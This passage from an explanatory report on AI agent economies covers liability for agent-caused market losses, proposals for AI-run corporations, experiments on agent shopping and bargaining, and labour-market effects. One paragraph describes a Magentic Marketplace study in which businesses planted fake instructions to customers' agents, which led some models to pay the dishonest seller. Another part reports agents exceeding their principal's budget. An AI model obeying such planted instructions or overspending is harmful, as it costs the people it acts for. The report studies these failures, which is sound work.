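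U.S. senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced AI to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They are mainly concerned with misuse and cyberattacks, so their plan might not affect agents that sell shares lawfully.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The most prominent court case about an AI agent that buys or sells is about the agent's access to a shop rather than losses it caused. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a tool that buys things on Amazon for its users, and Amazon got a court order blocking it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had broken computer-hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*.

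An appeals court rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity's AI shopping agent, reasoning that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). The court left its ruling in place in September while the underlying case continued (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

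If courts extended this reasoning to share trading, developers could argue that their customers had made the trades. But extending it that far would be a considerable stretch, because the judges were interpreting a hacking law and had not reached a final decision. No court appears to have decided who must pay when language-model agents together cause a market to fall.

### Treating the agents as one group

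"Virtual Agent Economies", the Google DeepMind paper that proposed sandbox economies, suggests that the law should treat a coordinated system of agents as one accountable entity, much like a company. Tracing harm to one agent may be impossible, because it could come from a flawed model, the software around it, bad data, a malicious user, a hacker, a failed safeguard or the way agents interact.

They draw on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can make decisions which do not simply repeat its members' views. For example, three agents might manage a fund that sells only if the price is likely to fall and the fund needs cash:

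| Agent | Will the price fall? | Does the fund need cash? | Should it sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the fund takes a majority vote on each of the first two questions, it will sell, even though two of its three agents, B and C, oppose the sale. It therefore makes sense to hold the fund responsible for how it combines its agents' views.

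But the four firms' agents have no common aim or way of making decisions. Treating them as a group would make each firm answer for other firms' agents, which it could neither see nor control, and a group that exists for ten minutes has no money to pay damages. One reply is to treat all members of a marketplace as the group and require each to pay into a compensation fund. Clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, already keep such funds in case a member defaults. Without a fund, group accountability fits a team of agents or a cartel better than independent sellers.

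### Companies run by AI

*How to Count AIs* begins with the more basic problem of identifying which agent acted. A single request might lead a model to create seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and disappear when the task is done. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued.

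An A-corp acts only through digital signatures, so nobody has to decide how many agents are inside it:

1. A public registry records the A-corp's human owners and the public keys that others use to check its signatures.
2. An AI manager holds the private master key. It gives other agents tokens with limited powers, for example to sell up to $50 million of shares before noon.
3. An agent signs each order using its token. The exchange checks the signature and rejects any order that goes beyond the token's limits.
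4. If something goes wrong, investigators follow the signature back to the token, then to the master key and the owners.

In the nurse's case, investigators could connect every sale to an A-corp even if the agents that placed the orders no longer existed. But knowing who sold would not show that anyone had done wrong. Arbel and colleagues expect each check to take roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, far too slow for the fastest trading firms.

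The proposal also aims to influence the agents themselves, because owners cannot supervise every decision. The article argues by analogy that if a supermarket employee commits a violent crime, punishing only the supermarket would be absurd, since the employee was in the best position to prevent it. AI agents need money and computing power for almost any goal, so an A-corp that pays damages has less to spend on its goals. Its managers would have a reason to avoid harm and to give broad powers only to agents that share their goals. A-corps that chose their agents badly would eventually run out of money. This argument relies on economic reasoning, and the article does not measure how much legal penalties would change the behaviour of real trading agents.

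#### Empty shells

Apart from the worry that AI-run companies would weaken human influence, the main objection is that owners could avoid paying for harm by using an A-corp with hardly any money. The authors favour limited liability, which means owners normally lose no more than they invested. Someone could put $10,000 into an A-corp and abandon it after it caused $1 million of damage.

Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay personally if their company has too little capital, or if they mix its money with their own or use it for fraud. Owners who order wrongdoing are liable in any case. Arbel and colleagues want courts to be strict about this, and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was necessary.

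However, a case they cite shows how hard such claims can be to win. In 1966 New York's highest court considered a taxi business that its owner had allegedly split among ten companies. The company in the case had two cabs, each with only the minimum $10,000 of insurance. The court held that these facts alone were not enough to make the owner pay personally for an injury. Requiring every A-corp to have enough capital or insurance in advance would protect victims more reliably.

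Customers might refuse to deal with a badly funded A-corp, but the nurse never chose to deal with any of the sellers. Arbel and colleagues accept that market pressure cannot protect strangers, which is one reason they want registration to become compulsory.

### Strict liability, insurance and bonds

Strict liability would make the firms or developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. They decide how agents work and can build the expected cost into their prices, whereas the nurse could do little to protect herself. She would still have to prove that their agents caused her loss.

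The main objection is that selling shares is usually harmless and often useful. Suppose investors like the nurse had to sell a million shares at $60, losing $35 million compared with the evening price. Split equally, that is $8.75 million per firm, or 17.5% of the value each sold. Firms facing such bills might stop their agents from selling even when clients urgently needed cash. A narrower rule could reduce this problem. For example, the exchange could announce when agents' total sales reached $100 million, and only firms whose agents kept selling after that would be liable.

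Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay victims, as it does for car accidents. It works best when claims are independent. Suppose that 10,000 trading agents each have a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a year. If their failures are independent, claims will average $10 million a year and rarely exceed $13 million. If they all run on the same faulty model and fail together, claims will be zero in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but an insurer that had saved $13 million would go bankrupt in the year the agents failed.

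Insurance could still be useful. Insurers could charge more for agents that rely on a popular model, and the industry could share the largest losses. American nuclear plant operators do something similar. Each buys its own insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers.

A bond is money that a firm deposits before its agents can trade. It is available even if the firm goes bankrupt, but choosing the amount is hard. A bond worth 1% of each firm's $60 million limit would raise $2.4 million in total, about 7% of the $35 million loss. Covering the whole loss would require each firm to deposit nearly 15% of its limit, which large firms could afford more easily than small ones. A shared fund would need less from each member, but careful firms would help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

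### When nobody can find the owner

An agent's owner may be anonymous, dead, bankrupt or in a country that will not enforce a judgment. Suppose the nurse wins her case, but nobody can trace the owner of one of the four selling agents. If each seller owes only its own share, she gets $13,125 and loses the remaining $4,375. If the sellers are jointly liable, the other three pay about $5,833 each and she gets the full $17,500. Joint liability also gives firms a reason to support a market that excludes anonymous agents.

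Arbel and colleagues would require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. A business that did not check would share liability for harm. An unregistered agent would be "unbanked" and would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue.

Some sellers might prefer anonymous customers, though, and companies could register wherever the rules were weakest. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime. Arbel and colleagues reply that countries such as the United States could make registration a condition of access to their markets and computing power. That would push agents that need either to register, but an agent that pays for computers abroad in cryptocurrency could still avoid the requirement.

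A compensation fund could pay victims even if nobody found the owner. In Britain, motor insurers finance payments to people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. The EU directive also allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, but only for the kinds of damage the directive covers. A fund for financial losses would need its own rules and a source of income. A levy of one basis point on $10 billion of daily trading by agents would raise $1 million a day, enough to cover the $35 million loss in 35 trading days.

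## How well agents bargain and choose for people

An agent can cost the person it acts for money even if no market crashes and nobody breaks a rule. It may agree to a poor price or favour a seller that pays its provider. Researchers have measured such losses mostly in simulated shops and once in a market where people sold their own belongings.

### Choosing a restaurant in Magentic Marketplace

In October 2025, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft used their simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, to test how well agents choose when every customer and business has an agent. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set of runs and building contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating.

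The researchers calculated each customer's benefit as

V·F − P,

where P is the price and V is the value of a suitable order, which they set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the order includes every item and the business has every feature, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, which costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with live music. Paying $10 for it gives a benefit of $12 ($22 − $10). If the restaurant turns out to have no music, the customer is $10 worse off. Welfare is the sum of all customers' benefits.

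Several leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, came close to the highest possible welfare when search was ideal, meaning that each agent started with the three businesses that suited its customer best. Agents did worse when they had to write their own queries and work through lists of results, but the leading models still beat a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. That rule ignores features, so it often picks a restaurant without music.

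#### Longer lists and first offers

Welfare fell for every model when the search tool returned more results. The highest possible total was about $2,200, and these approximate figures come from a summary by Bansal and colleagues:

| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 |
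| GPT-5 | $2,000 | $1,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 |

For GPT-5, the summary gives $1,400 in its text and about $1,100 in its chart. The lower figure fits the 44% fall reported in the full paper. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have performed better with a higher reasoning setting.

Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini was the exception. It went from about five messages per customer to more than 110 when it could see more businesses, but its choices still got worse. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a long list leads agents to contact unsuitable businesses, one of which may then make the first offer.

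Agents rarely waited for a second offer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first one 93% of the time, and GPT-4o took it every time. The first offer was typically 10 to 30 times as likely to be accepted as the third. The gap was smallest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, accepting the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could therefore gain more by replying a second sooner than by cutting its prices.

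The size of this advantage is less certain than its direction. The percentages are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each seems to come from only about 15 purchases, and a ratio of 14 to 1 may depend on a single customer. They also measure how often agents took the first offer, not how much their customers lost as a result.

First offers can also affect prices. In the double auction that Struski and colleagues ran, the first trader's opening offer varied widely from run to run. The other side's opening offers then clustered around it, although the rules didn't require this. A trader who opened with a greedy offer could therefore shift the whole market's starting point.

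Comparing more offers helps only if the agent uses what it learns. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), GPT-5.1 with reasoning set to high talked to nearly four buyers on average but sold to the best one only 47% of the time. With reasoning switched off, it talked to barely more than one buyer and sold to the best one 69% of the time. In that market, the buyer with the most money usually made the highest opening offer, so choosing a buyer by first offer worked well. An agent trained specifically to bargain did better by delaying agreement until the best buyer had raised its offer.

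#### Businesses that mislead agents

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put deceptive text in their descriptions, including invented awards and reviews, scare stories about rivals, and fake instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. The fake instructions made GPT-4o and two small open models send all payments to the dishonest business. Invented awards and reviews also worked on the small models. Sellers can deceive agents in other ways, such as by posing as several independent shops.

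Claims that resemble evidence seem to sway AI assistants more than sales pressure does. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested whether assistants would choose an unknown brand over a famous one when the two products were identical. Mentions of clinical trials or satisfied customers led them to choose the unknown brand 50–73% of the time, compared with 10–13% for sales tactics such as warnings that stock was running out.

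*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the influence of cues such as badges in dollars. If an agent is equally likely to choose a kettle for $50 and the same kettle with a "bestseller" badge for $54, the badge is worth $4 to the seller. The paper also found that shopping agents strongly favour options near the start of a list.

### Newer models in shops that steer them

Nobody appears to have repeated the Magentic experiment with models from late 2026. Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) came closest in *CAVEAT*. They built nine imitation online shops and gave agents 52 shopping tasks, each with exactly one best product among about 70.

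Each shop had a neutral version and a version that used eight common sales techniques, such as paid placement and extra costs that appear late in the purchase, to promote products other than the best one. Both versions had the same products and prices. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral versions and 17.3% of the time in the versions with sales techniques.

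Of the eight techniques, paid placement worsened agents' choices the most. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low reasoning setting, always bought the best product in a neutral general store. It did so only 63% of the time with paid placement alone, and 52% of the time with all eight techniques together. In another test, Li and colleagues moved an inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top of the results. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. After the move, they bought it in 48 of 60.

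Newer models resist steering better. When all eight techniques were used and the models reasoned only a little, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product in that store. GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and Sol 52%, rising to 90% when Sol reasoned at length. In a store with 2,112 products on 88 pages, Sol with long reasoning found the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 steered runs, because it stopped on the first page in all 50. A program that made the agent write down the customer's aims before browsing and check its decision before paying raised Sol's success in steered runs there to 80%.

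These rates don't predict losses in real shops, because real shops sometimes promote the best product. Li and colleagues also counted any second-best purchase as a failure, however small the difference.

#### Preferences the customer never stated

Agents also have to fill in what the people they act for leave unsaid. In the large store, some customers wanted a laptop that was both light and long-lasting. Of the laptops it had inspected, Sol tended to buy the one that was best on the quality the customer mentioned first, and it justified the choice by saying that the customer cared more about that quality.

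*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices between New York hotels. Five weak models picked the first hotel on the list 88–100% of the time. The others made widely different choices. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini averaged $393. At a reference price of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 valued an extra point on a ten-point review scale at $107, while Nano, the smallest model in the same family, valued it at $500.

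None of these choices is wrong, because the customer had not said how much quality was worth. But a family that switches to a cheaper agent could end up spending more on hotels without deciding to.

### When one side has the better agent

Shopping at fixed prices tests whether an agent can choose, while bargaining also tests its skill against an opponent's. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. Each buyer had a budget, and bargaining could last up to 30 rounds.

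When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models, bought from a copy of itself, it got 6% off the retail price. When it bought from GPT-3.5, it got 17% off, and the seller took in 14% less money. Two other weak sellers took in about 7% and 8% less. Weak buyers lost less, paying DeepSeek-R1 only 1–2% more than it paid its own copy. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 also won better deals than smaller ones, both as buyers and sellers.

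The dollar figures come from only 39 deals that every pair of models completed. The average payment was $1.4 million, so a few expensive homes probably dominate the percentages. GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, so two current agents might differ less.

Weak models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its principal's budget 12% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the strongest models. Some buyer agents revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

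#### Anthropic's office market

The best live evidence comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated in the office messaging system for a week without consulting them.

The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus versions, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

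On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are large differences given the median price of $12. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals. In one case, the same buyer paid $65 for the same broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain hard made no detectable difference to prices or sales.

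The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 28 people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred the same model, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. None of Haiku's deals went ahead either, so nobody experienced their consequences. On the other hand, participants could compare all four sets of results, which ordinary customers can't do. Someone who has stopped checking prices would be even less likely to notice a loss of two or three dollars.

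### Faster bargaining and richer principals

Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to bargain far more often than people do, and call this high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading. If a quicker or more persistent agent gets a better deal for the person it represents, other people will want agents like it, and the number of negotiations will grow. The extra bargaining could match resources more closely to what people want, but it could also widen the gap between people with good agents and people with bad ones.

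More frequent bargaining does not necessarily increase the loss. If a weak agent overpays by 2%, as some did in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a household that spends $30,000 a year through it loses $600, whether the agent makes a hundred purchases or a hundred thousand. Frequency matters if agents start to bargain over things that people now get at a fixed price or by waiting their turn, such as a delivery slot or a place in a queue. An agent that lost one cent in each of 500 such bargains a day would cost its user $1,825 a year. Nobody has measured such losses, because this kind of bargaining hardly exists yet.

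The larger worry is a loop in which richer people buy better agents, get richer by using them, and then buy even better ones. Experiments support the claim that better agents win better deals. It is also plausible that richer people would have better agents, since providers already charge more for some. Suppose a better agent costs $20 a month and saves 2% of what a household spends through it. The household would have to spend $12,000 a year through the agent to break even. A household that spends $100,000 would gain $1,760 after paying for the agent, while one that spends $10,000 would lose $40.

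But this is a one-off advantage to richer households. It would become a loop only if the extra $1,760 bought a still better agent. If everyone who can afford $20 a month gets the same model, the loop stops for most households. It could continue for firms that can buy more computing power for every negotiation. No study has followed principals over time to see whether gains from bargaining accumulate, so the full loop is conjecture.

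In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, buyer agents got an average discount nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest, and those with plenty of money tended to accept the first price they could afford. Part of the gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only make a deal at a discount. Still, telling an agent how much money is available seems to be a mistake.

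### An auction with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues propose a remedy based on an idea from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined people bidding for resources with equal amounts of money. Every user would receive the same budget of agent currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, data or priority in a queue.

The result is fair, in Dworkin's sense, if it passes the envy test: no user would rather have another user's resources and leftover money than their own. Suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and their agents bid for an hour of fast computing and access to a database. In credits, the resources are worth this much to them:

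| User | Computing | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 20 |
| Ben | 70 | 30 |

The price of each resource rises until one agent drops out. Ben's agent stops bidding for the computing at 70 credits, so Ana gets it for 70 and has 30 left. Ana's agent stops bidding for the database at 20, so Ben gets it for 20 and has 80 left.

If leftover credits keep their value, Ana's computing and credits are worth 110 to her (80 + 30), while Ben's database and credits would be worth 100 to her (20 + 80). Ben values his own share at 110 (30 + 80) and Ana's at 100 (70 + 30), so neither envies the other. Both wanted the computing more than the database, but Ben has 50 more credits than Ana to spend next time.

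#### Unequal bidding skill

Equal budgets prevent envy only if both agents bid well. Suppose the database sells first, and Ben's agent opens with a bid of 90. Ben wins the database but has only 10 credits left, so Ana gets the computing for 10. Her computing and remaining credits are worth 170 to her (80 + 90), while his database and remaining credits are worth 40 to him (30 + 10). Ana's share would be worth 160 to Ben, so the result fails the envy test.

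Better rules could prevent this mistake. If winners paid only the second-highest bid, Ben would pay 20 for the database despite bidding 90, and could still compete for the computing time. But no payment rule helps if his agent misunderstands what he wants. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that a more capable agent may make better use of whatever it wins. If Ana's agent can do in one hour what takes Ben's three, an equal share of computing time is worth more to her than to him.

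The budgets also have to stay equal. If users could sell credits for dollars, a rich user could buy other people's credits before the auction. Banning these sales would keep budgets equal, but it would also stop someone who needs rent money more than computing from selling their credits.

### People without an agent

Now suppose that Carla has no agent and that the computing is worth 75 credits to her. Nobody bids for her, so Ana still pays 70 and the auction still passes the envy test, which covers only the people taking part. Giving Carla 100 credits would not help unless she had a practical way to spend them. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people who lack agents, or don't want to use them, would need some other mechanism. A public agent that anyone could use would help only the first group.

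In ordinary markets, many sellers advertise a low price and make their profit from fees that careless customers pay. If agents help half the customers avoid those fees, sellers may raise the advertised price for everyone, so people without agents could end up paying more.

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car rental market in which language models played 200 renters and six firms. The firms charged a fee for returning a car without refuelling it, which only the driver could avoid. They also charged for an optional extra unless the customer cancelled it online. Once the firms' pricing had settled, half the renters received an assistant. A tenth never got one.

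With prices and fees held constant, the assistants saved their users $13.70 a day, out of daily spending of about $100. Once the firms could respond, they raised the daily rate by about $4.40 and the saving fell to $8.70. Lower bills accounted for $5.00 of this. The other $3.70 came from completed bookings, because renters without help sometimes failed to finish one and had to take expensive taxis.

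Renters who never had an assistant paid $0.40 a day more, with a 95% interval from $0.60 less to $1.30 more. A simpler simulation, in which renters and firms followed fixed rules, had predicted an extra $3.60. The firms run by language models raised their rates but also cut their fees, which helped everyone who would otherwise have paid those fees.

Applying this result directly to real customers would be unwise, because the simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas only 0.1–1% of real shoppers in one tracking study opened a licence agreement. Huang and Xiao also found that the outcome for people without assistants depended mainly on how firms set their fees.

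Users may get most of the benefit of an assistant without giving it much control. Without help, renters cancelled the optional extra in time in 36% of rentals. An assistant that could cancel it for them raised this to 97%, and one that could only give advice and reminders raised it to 93%.

### Providers that also earn from sellers

A skilled agent can still choose badly for its user if its provider profits from the wrong choice. Suppose two kettles suit a shopper equally well. One costs $40 from a shop that pays the agent's provider nothing, and the other costs $50 from a shop that pays the provider 5% of each sale. If the agent picks the second, its provider earns $2.50 and the shopper spends an extra $10. If both shops paid 5%, the provider would earn only 50 cents more from the $50 kettle. If both paid the same flat fee per sale, it would earn nothing extra, though it would still profit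 when people bought things they didn't need.

Meta's planned fee for sales that Muse helps complete creates a similar incentive, though that doesn't show that Muse favours any seller. Rothschild and colleagues think paid priority is very likely to influence rankings wherever a few companies control how agents find sellers.

*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) analyses how a provider might divide its customers between free plans with advertising and paid plans without it. A more capable model better understands what a user wants, which makes its advertising space more valuable. That gives the provider a reason to improve the free plan, but a better free plan also makes people less willing to pay to avoid advertisements. In the paper's analysis, adding advertising makes some users of the free plan better off and people who pay for an ad-free plan worse off. Advertising would therefore not always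 leave poorer users worse off, although their agents would be the ones funded by advertisers.

Experiments with people suggest that a chatbot can steer purchases. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes two experiments on choosing e-books, with about 400 participants in each of five groups. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), many more people chose a sponsored book when a chatbot actively promoted it than when it appeared prominently in search results. The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so quality can't explain the difference. However, the groups did not differ significantly when participants could either keep their book or take $1, so it is unclear whether the chatbot left people worse off.

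Users can partly defend themselves against biased recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier tests of sponsored recommendations on twelve models. A short instruction from the user removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve, except when the sponsored product was harmful. This defence works when the provider has asked the model to favour a sponsor but the model still follows the user's request for a fair comparison. It would not reveal sellers that the provider had left out of the search, and a comparison table is little use to someone who has told the agent to buy without asking.

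## Work and income in an economy of agents

A freelance translator offers to translate a furniture importer's 20-page Italian catalogue into English in two days for $600. Instead, the importer's agent splits the catalogue into pages, offers them to translation agents, and gets all 20 drafts within a minute for $8 in total. It then pays the translator $60 to check them. The translator earns 90% less from the job, although no firm has laid anybody off.

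### How an agent market differs from automation inside a firm

When a translation agency automates, it has to choose software, reorganise its work and perhaps dismiss staff. Its rivals may take years to follow, and until then their translators can charge the old rates. In an agent market, the customer can switch to agents without making any of these changes. Tomašev and colleagues cite a proposed system called COALESCE, in which an agent breaks a job into parts, compares the cost of doing each part itself with the cost of hiring another agent, and contracts out the parts that others can do for less. A firm too small to build its own system could hire an agent to translate a single page.

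The price of 40 cents a page then affects every translator at once, whoever their clients are. A human translator can charge more only for something the agents lack, such as knowledge of furniture or a reputation for taking responsibility for mistakes.

At first, the importer keeps the $532 saving, though competition may push importers to pass it on to shoppers. The $8 goes to the owners of the translation agents, who pay for models, computing and perhaps a marketplace fee. But if one company controlled all the translation agents, it could charge almost $540 and still be cheaper than the human translator. Competition between providers therefore matters as much as automation. Tomašev and colleagues worry that owners of capital and a small group of highly skilled people will get most of the gains, especially if the rich also have agents that bargain better.

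Lower prices could also create work. At about a ninth of the old price, the importer might order the catalogue in five languages, and firms that had never paid for a translation might start. If each check took a tenth of the time, the translator could do ten times as many jobs at $60 each and earn as much as before.

### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the standard way to analyse such changes. In their account, production consists of many tasks, and firms assign each task to people or to capital, which includes machines and software. Automation then affects workers in three ways:

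- Displacement: capital takes over tasks that people used to do, which lowers the demand for labour.
- Productivity: production becomes cheaper and total income grows, which raises the demand for the tasks people still do.
- New tasks: people find work that did not exist before, such as checking agents' translations.

Suppose a town has 100 workers and a total income of $10 million. Production consists of ten tasks, each with an equal share of spending. People do six of them, so they earn 60% of the income. Agents then take over two of the six.

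| Case | Total income | Labour's share | Average pay | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | 60% | $60,000 | $4 million |
| Agents take two tasks, small savings | $12 million | 40% | $48,000 | $7.2 million |
| Agents take two tasks, large savings | $16 million | 40% | $64,000 | $9.6 million |
| Large savings and one new task for people | $16 million | 45% | $72,700 | $8.7 million |

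Labour's share falls in every case, but average pay falls only when the savings are small. Workers break even only if total income grows by half. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for machines that are just good enough to replace people but don't make production much cheaper.

They estimated that displacement and new tasks roughly balanced in the United States between 1947 and 1987, but that displacement then sped up while new tasks appeared more slowly. Agents could further weaken the effect of new tasks on demand for workers, because a flexible agent may be able to do a new task as soon as somebody thinks of it.

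### Whether wages hold up when agents can do most work

Average pay equals labour's share of income multiplied by output per worker, so it can rise while the share falls. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that this is the more likely result. They calculate the labour share that would maximise wages, which depends on capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve industrialised countries they examined, so further automation should raise wages. They also estimate that labour's falling share accounted for 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. But their theory assumes competitive markets, which a dominant agent provider would undermine.

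*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models how AI's effect on wages and labour's share of income depends on σ, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with AI. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use σ% more AI relative to labour. In this model, more AI lowers labour's share if σ is above 1, but lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. If α is one third and σ is between 1 and 3, more AI gives workers a smaller share of income but higher pay. An agent market could well raise σ, since replacing a person would take seconds, but nobody has measured by how much.

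Some workers can earn less even if average pay rises. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) separates workers whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine programmers, from those whose work it complements. Workers in the first group compete with AI, so their wages fall as it improves, even if few of them have to change jobs.

#### When computing can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers the extreme case, in which computers can do all economically valuable work and computing power keeps growing without limit. People would still have jobs, because computing would be scarce enough to have other valuable uses. If AI can do all of a person's tasks, the wage equals the value of the computing needed to replace that person. Total output is then

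A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit of computing. Labour's share is H/(Q + H). If H is 100, the share is 50% when Q is 100, 10% when Q is 900 and 1% when Q is 9,900. Wages stay the same throughout, while nearly all income goes to the owners of computing. People might keep some work that growth doesn't depend on, such as live performance, but it would pay less than the computing that could replace them.

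Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as without AI. If they weren't, a group of workers could produce more by setting up a zone without AI and working as before. But this argument covers only total wages, so translators could still lose while nurses gain. It also compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing at all, so total wages could still fall from their 2026 level. And the zone would need land and energy, which the owners of AI would want too. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and income from land combined would still rise, though workers who own no land might not share in that gain.

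In a 2024 model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages collapse once machines can do every human task, and may fall sooner if automation outpaces investment.

The speed of automation also affects wages. Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly if a shortage of computing slows automation. If computing is plentiful and firms adopt each new ability immediately, pay can drop suddenly, especially when AI takes over an occupation's last task. A market where anybody can hire the newest agent in seconds looks more like the second case.

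### Employment figures in late 2026

No published figure isolates the effect of agent markets on earnings. The available evidence covers AI in general, including chatbots and software that firms use internally. Payroll counts also leave out self-employed people such as the translator.

Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that American unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026 because the workforce shrank by about 178,000 people. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, whereas analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Hourly pay rose 3% over the year, less than the 3.7% rise in prices. The economist Carl Weinberg still called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one.

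AI may be reducing hiring more than it increases layoffs. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict, according to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

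The size of the shortfall also depends heavily on the method. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the same institute's chief economist, compared a different set of industries with their 2015–2019 trend and found a shortfall twice as large. Output in these industries kept growing as employment shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Automation could explain this, but so could other improvements in productivity.

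Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). The count leaves out jobs that firms stopped filling, and it relies on companies to give the true reason for their cuts. The bank's estimates of AI's net effect on employment are larger. In April it estimated a loss of about 16,000 jobs a month (Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt*, 2026), and in June it estimated 11,000.

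Goldman also estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few would suit a former translator. Layoffs attributed to AI had dropped to about 1,200 in October, but Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects them to rise in the next recession, because firms have often delayed automation layoffs until downturns. Briggs thinks AI could eventually displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026).

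Customer service may be the closest precedent for agent markets, because software there competes directly with people on speed and price. Goldman sees AI holding back employment in customer service, marketing, graphic design and some technology jobs. In August the bank still called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to Wilkins's *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (2026). By late October, Goldman had warned in a memo that they had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

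### Retraining

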